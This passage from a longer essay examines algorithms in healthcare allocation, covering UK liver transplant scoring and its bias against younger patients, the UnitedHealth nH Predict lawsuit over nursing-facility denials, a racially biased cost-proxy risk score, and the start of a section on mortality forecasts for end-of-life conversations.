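Patients spent less time in the department, and some got care who might otherwise have gone without. But the share who left before staff had decided what to do with them barely changed, from 2.3 per cent in the first period to 2.2 per cent in the second. The tool probably did not cause the whole increase in patient numbers, since a stay that is 5 per cent shorter makes room for only about 5 per cent more patients.

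The hospitals' revenue rose by $15.4 million. Most of an emergency department's costs stay the same however many patients come, so Levin and colleagues estimate that costs rose by only $2.9 million and operating margin by $12.6 million. Policy analysts usually assume instead that every visit costs the same, which would reduce the gain to $0.9 million. Levin and colleagues argue that hospital managers should use the first method when deciding whether to buy.

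Their model also covers a department with no queue outside, where faster work brings in no extra patients. There the hospital gains by cutting overtime and contract staff, and a tool that speeds work up by 5 per cent is worth up to $8.00 a visit, compared with up to $66.02 in a crowded department. In the model, then, saved time has value only as more patients or fewer paid hours. If nurses used all of it to sit with frightened patients, the hospital would get neither and would have to give up most of the $12.6 million.

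## Ranking patients for donated livers

Doctors in an emergency department eventually see nearly everyone who waits, but a donated liver usually goes to one person, and some of the others on the list die before another suitable one arrives. Deciding who receives a scarce resource is called allocation, and allocating livers is probably the best case for algorithms in medicine. The candidates live all over the country, so no doctor can meet them all, and survival is easy to count afterwards. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, add that transplant authorities generally publish their criteria even when people apply them. Putting those criteria into software is therefore a fairly small step.

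### Ranking by urgency

For two decades most countries have given livers first to the patients likeliest to die soon without one. The usual measure is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which uses three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it, the INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. The original allocation formula was

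MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. For a patient with bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.5, the terms are 5.24 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43 = 22.13, which rounds to 22 on a scale from 6 to 40. MELD predicts urgency more accurately than clinicians do, according to Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, so Meehl's old finding holds here too.

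The United States has since replaced the formula twice. In 2016 it added blood sodium, and in 2023 it moved to MELD 3.0, which added the protein albumin and gives women an extra 1.33 points. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, so a woman whose kidneys were failing as badly as a man's got a lower score. Before MELD 3.0, the formula had consistently ranked women too low for some twenty years. With normal sodium and albumin, the blood tests in the example now give a man a score of 22 and a woman 24.

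MELD also captures little of the risk to patients whose main danger is something other than liver failure, such as a tumour. American doctors can ask for an exception for these patients. According to OPTN (2023), the network that sets American allocation policy, each request goes to five randomly assigned reviewers.

### Ranking by benefit

Ranking by urgency puts the sickest patients first, but they may also be the most likely to die after the operation. The UK therefore ranks most adults by how much longer a transplant would keep them alive. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, defines transplant benefit in its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

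The Transplant Benefit Score, in use since March 2018, estimates this from 21 characteristics of the patient and 7 of the donor. One statistical model predicts the patient's chance of still being alive at each point over the next five years without a transplant, S₀(t). Another predicts the same chance with this liver, S₁(t). The score is the area between the two curves:

TBS = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, from today to five years from now.

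The area under each curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live during those five years, so the score is measured in extra days of life, up to about 1,826. The score also depends on the donor's characteristics, so the software ranks everyone again for each liver.

Two invented patients show how this can reverse the ranking. Mr Hall is very ill and has a bad heart, while Mrs Reid is less ill and otherwise healthy.

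| | Mr Hall | Mrs Reid |
|---|---|---|
| MELD score | 30 | 22 |
| Expected days alive in the next five years, no transplant | 150 | 400 |
| Expected days alive in the next five years, this liver | 1,000 | 1,550 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 850 | 1,150 |

Mr Hall ranks first by urgency and Mrs Reid by benefit. He will probably die within months without this liver, but she may well live until the next one arrives. The benefit score leaves out that possibility because it compares getting this liver with never having a transplant. Ranking by benefit could still work better across the whole list. Before the UK adopted it, a simulation compared it with ranking by need, ranking by expected outcome and the existing system. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

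Early results were encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant reported that in the scheme's first 33 months, 3 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list, compared with 6 per cent before. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that survival after transplant had not fallen in the first two years.

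Longer-term figures don't show that the early improvement lasted. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025. Since then, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the supply of livers also changes, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the score.

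### Liver cancer and a change nobody tested

People with liver cancer are in danger partly from the tumour, which can grow while their blood tests hardly change. Early deaths and removals fell for every type of patient except those with liver cancer. By 2020, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the committee monitoring the scheme had raised concerns about how many livers these patients were being offered. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite independent simulations, published in *The Lancet* in 2023, which suggested that the score was too simple to predict accurately how much these patients would benefit.

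Repairing the formula took a long time. When statisticians re-estimated it, they got unexpected results, so they examined the registration year that the model used as its baseline. NHS Blood and Transplant records that its liver advisers agreed in spring 2021 to replace the earliest year with the most recent group, from 2013 to 2016. The new estimates came into use in October 2022. Although the formula was fitted to data, people still decided what it should count. Seven months after the change, following committee discussions, the agency set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero, even though it was statistically significant for patients without cancer.

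The liver scheme also had a software error. In September 2019, an untested change reached it alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and for eight days the change altered how many patients appeared by name in the rankings.

### Why younger patients wait

The five-year limit causes a different problem. Suppose a man of 30 would live two and a half years without a transplant and forty years with one, while a man of 62 would live nine months without one and twelve years with one. The transplant would give the younger man 37.5 extra years and the older man 11.25. But if the count stops at five years, the younger man gains 2.5 years and the older man 4.25, so the older man gets the liver.

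PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The statement quotes a modelling study from the Edinburgh transplant unit, published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024, which calculated scores for about 1,800 patients. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although their livers were equally diseased by the standard measures. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger ones had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour older patients in this way.

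Most of that gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which had a median of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, both groups were expected to live for nearly all of the five years (1,599 and 1,573 days), so the five-year limit leaves out anything the younger patients gain later. Biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate, according to the study. If older patients do die much sooner without a transplant, the score's own criteria justify giving them some priority. The scheme did even out death rates between age groups.

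A longer horizon would not simply put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant adds 4.9 years of life at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 onwards. These averages also count only the years up to a chosen horizon, so they omit some of the years that young patients gain. But they suggest that patients in their thirties and forties benefit about as much as those in their fifties and sixties, which is hard to reconcile with a score nearly twice as high for the older group.

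Ranking patients by survival also doesn't account for what the wait is like. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood. One patient in the joint statement waited over three years for a transplant at 39, and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another had itching so constant that sleep was almost impossible. Patients with itching like this are on a separate list for "variant syndromes", and the software assigns about one liver in ten to that list by a random draw. The designers had no common scale for comparing itching with early death, so they set a fixed share of livers for each list.

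### What doctors can still decide

A surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline a liver offered to a patient on the basis of the score. The surgeon cannot accept it for somebody else, because the offer is only for the named patient. In the scheme's first ninety months, 69 patients received eleven or more offers and one received 34. These repeated offers show that coming top of the ranking does not guarantee a transplant. They do not prove that the ranking was wrong, since a liver may be damaged or the wrong size.

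The score also applies to only a minority of liver transplants. Of the 6,623 in those ninety months, 2,389, or about 36 per cent, went through named offers to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, the group it ranks. Children and patients in immediate danger have separate priority. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to a regional transplant centre, whose doctors can choose any patient on their list.

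PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls this regional discretion a lifeline because doctors have used it to help patients whom the score leaves waiting. It is an unusually clear case of human judgement correcting an algorithm. But these livers carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure, so some patients disadvantaged by the formula get a riskier organ as compensation. Whether they get one depends on where they live and what their doctors think of the formula.

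If a patient does not meet the criteria for joining the list, their doctor can appeal to a national panel, where at least four other centres have to agree. In 2025 there was no equivalent formal appeal for patients already on the list who objected to a low rank, and a review of the scheme that year recommended creating one.

### Reasons a patient can be given

The case for requiring explanations is strongest where one patient may die because another was chosen. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy matters for justice, since a bad prediction wastes a liver, but argue that fairness also depends on how the decision was reached. A patient who is passed over is entitled to ask why. If nobody can answer, nobody can check whether the decision rested on something irrelevant or hold anyone responsible for it.

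They mainly criticize neural networks, which can find complicated patterns in data but do not show how much each fact contributed to the result. Even if developers remove a patient's ethnicity or address, a combination of other facts may stand in for it. Rueda and colleagues think the Transplant Benefit Score is harder to explain than MELD but still explainable enough, because anyone with the formula can work out the weight of each of its 28 inputs.

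The philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy matters more than being able to explain how a prediction was made. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, and were justified by evidence that they did. This is a good argument about treatment, where the patient who takes the drug benefits from it, but it is weaker for allocation. A patient who is passed over gains nothing from the accuracy of a prediction that sends the liver to someone else, so he has to be given some other reason to accept it.

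Committees are not obviously better than algorithms at giving reasons. Segal argues in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* that most patients never learn that a doctor has rationed their care. Doctors can exaggerate how ill their own patients are, and the result may depend on who is on duty. An algorithm at least makes the rule explicit, so the public can argue about it. But Segal does not think such systems are ready to ration care, and a formula does not stop doctors from exaggerating. In a German scandal exposed in 2012, doctors had falsified patients' records to move them up the liver waiting list.

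The UK scheme suggests that both sides are asking for too little. Its formula is explainable in Rueda's sense, but the patient organisations still complained in 2025 that the weights were unclear. A 30-year-old would not have learned much about the effect of age from reading the weights. Researchers found that effect by running patients through the formula and comparing the results.

Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used account of fair rationing requires that the reasons for a rule be public and that fair-minded people accept them as relevant. It also requires a way to appeal and regulation to enforce the other conditions. In *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, Heinrichs (2023) objects that a rule can meet these conditions and still treat groups very differently. American kidney allocation once gave great weight to matching the tissue of donor and patient, which made transplants last longer.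 Most donors were white, so patients of colour received fewer kidneys, although race was not part of the rule. Insurers' software that used past cost as a proxy for need had a similar effect. Heinrichs wants authorities to measure a rule's effect on each group as well as debate the reasons for it. For livers, that would mean publishing waiting times and deaths by age and disease, along with a calculator that lets patients see their own score.

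### What the public would count

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, at Oxford and Monash universities, surveyed 172 UK adults about using AI to allocate livers. Of these, 69.2 per cent considered it acceptable, compared with 84.3 per cent for AI in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be less biased than people (82 per cent) and more consistent (89 per cent), but 73.3 per cent thought it would take less account of the nuances of individual cases. They rated accuracy as the most important quality in a decision-maker, and interpretability and empathy as the least important. This counts against the argument of Rueda and colleagues, who themselves cite research in which people gave up explanations for accuracy when treatment was scarce.

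These were quick answers from an online panel, and the question about acceptability did not offer a human alternative. Support was also conditional, since 87.2 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI. About one person in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used. If they meant it, the loss of donated livers could outweigh the gains from a better formula.

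Most respondents thought that younger patients should have some priority and that quality of life should count, but the score then in use across the UK favoured older patients and ignored quality of life. People can evidently approve of using algorithms for allocation while disagreeing with the one in use.

Their preferences would be difficult to turn into a formula, though. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital write rules for allocating kidneys. They chose between pairs of patients who differed in, for example, years of life gained, time on the list and number of dependants, and explained their choices. One participant cared whether patients had children, but not whether they had one or two. Others ignored small differences in waiting time,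 or counted waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar.

Many interviewees felt that adding up weighted factors came closest to how they had decided, but they could say only which factors mattered more, not by how much. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" so that nobody would have to feel guilty, which is close to Rueda and colleagues' worry about responsibility.

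This complicates the contrast between allocation and intimate decisions, since in both cases people seem to work out what they value through conversation. With livers, as with triage thresholds, that conversation can happen beforehand and include people who will never need a transplant.

### Who chose the values

In the UK, that conversation was mostly between specialists. In November 2013 a working group began comparing ways to offer livers. Its instructions were to recommend the system that would result in the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. Patient groups discussed the principles at annual meetings, but the working group's instructions had already limited the comparison to length of life, leaving out quality of life. NHS Blood and Transplant lists six doctors and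 two statisticians as the members of the group that later revised the estimates.

Statisticians should estimate the weights on the 28 characteristics, because those weights come from records of how long past patients lived. The moral choice is to count every day alive equally for five years and to ignore any days after that. Applying this rule identically to every patient prevents favouritism, but it doesn't give a 39-year-old patient a reason to accept the rule.

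According to PSC Support, a September 2025 draft of the scheme's review recommended a simpler score based on need, which would include measures of quality of life and other clinical factors and would no longer use age without adjustment. It also proposed a calculator for checking scores. The draft acknowledged that there was not yet a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, and that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

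In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow. One of the two people leading that work is Ian Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds who co-wrote the *Lancet* papers criticising the score.

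## Insurers' algorithms for rehabilitation and extra care

An insurer can gain a great deal by refusing treatment, unlike an authority that ranks patients for donated livers, which has to give each usable liver to somebody. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's Medicare programme for older people, the government pays companies a largely fixed sum for each member, and money they do not spend on care can become profit. Congress brought these companies in partly to control costs, and some of the care they refuse is presumably unnecessary. But no blood test shows how many more days of physiotherapy a 91-year-old with a broken leg needs, which makes rehabilitation a tempting place to save money.

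Insurers decide whether to pay for a stay before it begins, through prior authorisation, and when to stop paying, through continued-stay review. The American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024) summarises an investigation which found that the three largest insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, refused prior authorisation far more often for care after a hospital stay than for other care between 2019 and 2022. Hospitals also have an interest in these decisions, since they cannot easily discharge a patient who has nowhere to go.

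### From a forecast to the last day of payment

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, often after a hospital stay. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain and how much help they will need at home.

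Estimating how long a patient will stay can be useful to the patient. If similar people went home after about 17 days, staff can order a bath rail and arrange home care in the first week instead of the last.

The forecast date can also become the day payment stops, even if nobody programmed the tool to deny anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes most of the steps. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help decide when to review the patient's records. The coordinator may authorise more days but not refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician, who can refuse. The patient then gets a notice, and payment can end soon afterwards. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, learned on 14 September 2023 that her coverage would end on 16 September.

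UnitedHealth maintains that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Even so, the forecast influences when someone reviews whether the patient still needs to stay. A patient who would fail a review on day 17 gets another week of therapy if the review falls on day 24.

The plaintiffs allege much tighter control. Citing the health news site STAT, they claim naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast number of days, and disciplined or dismissed staff who deviated. For a 20-day forecast, 1 per cent is about five hours. Nobody can predict one person's recovery that precisely, so staff could have met a target for each patient only by fitting the stay to the forecast. If the target applied to each coordinator's average instead, one patient who needed ten extra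 days would have put pressure on the coordinator to shorten other patients' stays.

Such a target would also make the tool look accurate, because a stay that the insurer ends on the forecast day counts as a correct forecast. If naviHealth then added these stays to its database, the tool would be trained partly on the results of its own forecasts. A hospital can check a triage score against deaths and emergency operations, but an insurer partly controls how long its members stay in a nursing facility.

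### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke a leg and an ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped because it considered further days medically unnecessary. By then he had spent a month lying still, followed by about two and a half weeks of physiotherapy, and his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. His appeal failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

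Two families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients joined them. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide coverage. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that UnitedHealth called the allegations unfounded. The company insisted that medical directors make the decisions. Its position may have become more precise over time. The judge's 2025 opinion recorded the company as denying "any use" of nH Predict, perhaps as shorthand for any use in deciding coverage, whereas the 2026 memorandum explains how coordinators use the tool to schedule reviews.

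Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in February 2025 on which claims against UnitedHealth could go ahead (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Medicare patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim waived the requirement because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process so that no court could review them. He had to take these allegations as true at that stage.

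Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised members in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

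The lawsuit is about whether doctors or software made the decisions, so it will probably not establish whether Mr Lokken needed more therapy. UnitedHealth could win on this point if doctors made every decision, even if they decided badly, and could lose if software made good decisions.

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back, in some categories, to 2017. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires documents on the purpose of the nH Predict tool, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay and discipline of staff who used the tool. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the tool's source code, underlying data or medical guidelines. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth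 until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the companies got an extra month, until 29 April, to comply.

In a later filing, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because their premiums paid for a review by clinicians that they did not get. In September Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Both dates may have changed, since the court asked the parties to propose new ones in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September.

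### The "90 per cent error rate"

The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed on appeal, meaning that they think this is true but have not yet proved it. News reports often repeat this as a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare.

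If both figures are right, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials, winning 18 and losing 2. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 90 per cent. But someone who is confused, exhausted and living alone may not appeal even with a strong case, and 20 appeals cannot show which effect is larger.

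The plaintiffs also claim that UnitedHealth usually defaults or pays when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, some of the reversals behind the 90 per cent figure show only that the company avoided a ruling. The figure also leaves out the independent reviewers, called quality improvement organisations, who hear the first appeal when an insurer cuts off a stay. These reviewers clearly did not side with the plaintiffs nine times out of ten. Kell won one such appeal and lost the next, and two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, lost theirs. The reviewers may have been wrong, since Clemens fell three days after going home and soon afterwards had a brain haemorrhage.

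In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published much better figures, covering prior authorisation at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. The figures in this table come from PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) and HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026).

| Request to enter | Refused | Refusals reversed when appealed |
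|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |

For nursing facilities, patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of refusals. For every 10,000 requests, there were 1,200 refusals, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Insurers therefore reversed at least 17 per cent of all their refusals, a far more reliable figure than the plaintiffs'. A reversal can reflect paperwork missing from the first request, but the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some people medically necessary care, according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. It is unknown how many of the 984 refusals that nobody appealed were justified.

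naviHealth handled half of all the nursing-facility requests and refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent where insurers did the work themselves, as EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services* reports. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. It is tempting to blame the algorithm for this, but by UnitedHealth's account coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the period studied. If that is true, people were making these decisions without it.

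UnitedHealth also refused 66 per cent of requests for care in rehabilitation hospitals, where it says naviHealth does not use the tool. That care is more expensive and has different criteria, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable, but the figures suggest that removing the software alone would not make an insurer approve requests readily. For-profit insurers refused more requests than non-profit ones, which the investigators thought might reflect financial incentives.

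Some evidence points the other way. Elkins's March order cites a finding from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. However, UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff, procedures and software at the same time, so the increase does not show how much effect the software had.

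### When past spending stands in for need

The best-measured harm from an American allocation algorithm involved no denials. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software scored every patient without using race and automatically flagged the top 3 per cent.

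The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much help the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for being flagged, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

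Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A working tool could not have achieved this, because the simulation used knowledge of how ill people turned out to be. When the researchers trained new models to make real predictions, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent if the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted chronic illness.

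The software referred many patients with lower scores to their primary care doctors, who could put them forward for the programme. The doctors' choices made up for only a small part of the bias.

The manufacturer, which journalists identified as UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

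nH Predict could have a similar flaw. The number of days a past patient stayed is a proxy for the number they needed, and some left because a daughter could take them in, or because their insurer had stopped paying. A model fitted to those stays predicts when people leave, which may be before they are ready. Testing for this would take the data that Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over.

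### Rules that require an individual judgement

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that insurers may not rely on an algorithm instead of those circumstances. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare sent insurers guidance with an example almost identical to the nH Predict case. An insurer may use software to forecast the length of a stay, but it may not end the stay based on the forecast alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

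California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and clinical circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group. These rules address the plaintiffs' complaint, but they probably do little for people in their position. Several of the plaintiffs lived in California, but they had Medicare Advantage plans, and Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal law overrides state rules for those plans.

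While regulators were restricting algorithms in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the government introduced them into traditional Medicare. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare thinks doctors overuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports fewer than 400,000 prior-approval reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage.

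Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make any refusal, and the pilot excludes emergencies and services that would be risky to delay. But Medicare pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. Even with a clinician making each refusal, the companies still have a financial incentive to reduce the care patients receive.

### What a signature is worth

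A clinician can sign off on a decision without reviewing the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checked each claim's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. Claims that did not match went to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. According to the report, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

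Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive tests and procedures. The company also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. PxDx does differ in these ways from decisions about nursing facility stays, where a refusal can send someone home too early, but it can still leave a patient with an unexpected bill.

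The reply does not explain why a doctor was involved. If the list of diagnoses is enough to decide a claim, reading the file would add nothing, and Cigna could call the decision automated and defend the list. If a patient's circumstances could justify an exception, someone has to look at them, which is impossible in 1.2 seconds. Patients have sued over the system, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set an October 2026 deadline for their motion to represent a wider group.

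Speed is the easiest sign to measure, but a reviewer could spend twenty minutes on a file and still defer to the forecast, out of automation bias or because disagreeing is bad for their career. A signature should count as judgement only if the reviewer has at least seen the patient's records and is free to approve more care without penalty. Whether a person's involvement is real also matters under European law. At naviHealth, the documents on pay and discipline may be better evidence of this than the job titles of its roughly 122 medical directors.

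Outsiders could also test medical directors statistically, as Alur and colleagues tested emergency physicians. The test would compare patients with the same forecast to see whether the directors stopped paying for those who had recovered and kept paying for those who had not. If refusals follow the forecast regardless of the patients' progress, the directors are adding nothing.

According to the complaint, Kell asked after each denial for the name of the doctor who had decided she no longer needed care, and UnitedHealth would not tell her. A doctor may well have studied her case carefully, but could not answer to her for the decision while the company withheld the doctor's name.

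### The case for faster approvals

Slow human review also harms patients. HealthDay reports that people who appeal a refusal of rehabilitation usually wait in hospital, often for five or six days, and risk infections and falls while they are there. Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage insurers seven days to answer an ordinary request for prior authorisation and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. Seven days is still a long wait, given that insurers approve most requests.

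Software could give most of those answers immediately. Insurers approved 88 per cent of requests for nursing facilities in June 2024, so if a tool could recognise the clear cases, clinicians would need to read only the doubtful ones. In 2025 the large American insurers promised that by 2027 they would give at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals in real time when requests included all the necessary records. Both the federal rule and SB 1120 require a professional to make or review refusals but let software speed up approvals. It makes sense to treat the two differently because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient unable to walk, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

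This is probably the best use of algorithms in insurance, but a doctor who sees only the requests that the software did not approve may come to treat each one as a likely refusal. An insurer could show whether this happens by publishing how often its doctors approve these requests. If they almost never do, the software is in practice making the refusals as well as the approvals.

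## Predicting death to prompt conversations about end-of-life wishes

Some cancer clinics use forecasts of death to start conversations with patients, whereas an insurer may use one to decide when to stop paying for care. Every week a model estimates which patients with upcoming appointments are most likely to die within six months, and their oncologists get a message suggesting they ask those patients what matters to them. Software goes through thousands of records and a person has the conversation, which fits the proportionality principle. These systems are meant for patients like the man considering more chemotherapy, whom nobody has asked what he is afraid of.

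### Why the conversation seldom happens

In a serious illness conversation, a clinician talks with a patient, and often the family, about what the patient understands of the illness, what they hope for and how much treatment they want. Many clinicians follow a guide from the research centre Ariadne Labs. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes how two British hospital sites use it. Clinicians choose patients by asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the person died in the next 12 months, which is known as the "surprise question". Patients get an information sheet and can decline. Those who accept come back for a 30-minute appointment, twice the usual length, and can bring a relative or friend.

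Most patients with cancer die without any record of a conversation about their end-of-life wishes. One reason is that doctors are too hopeful. Oncologists identify only 35 per cent of the patients who will die within six months, according to Manz, Chivers and colleagues, in *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality*. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, list other reasons that have little to do with forecasting: lack of time and training, avoidance, and fear of taking away a patient's hope. Many clinicians also believe that the subject belongs at the very end of life, and *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* notes that they often raise it only in the last month. By then the patient may have few choices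 left.

### From blood tests to a text message

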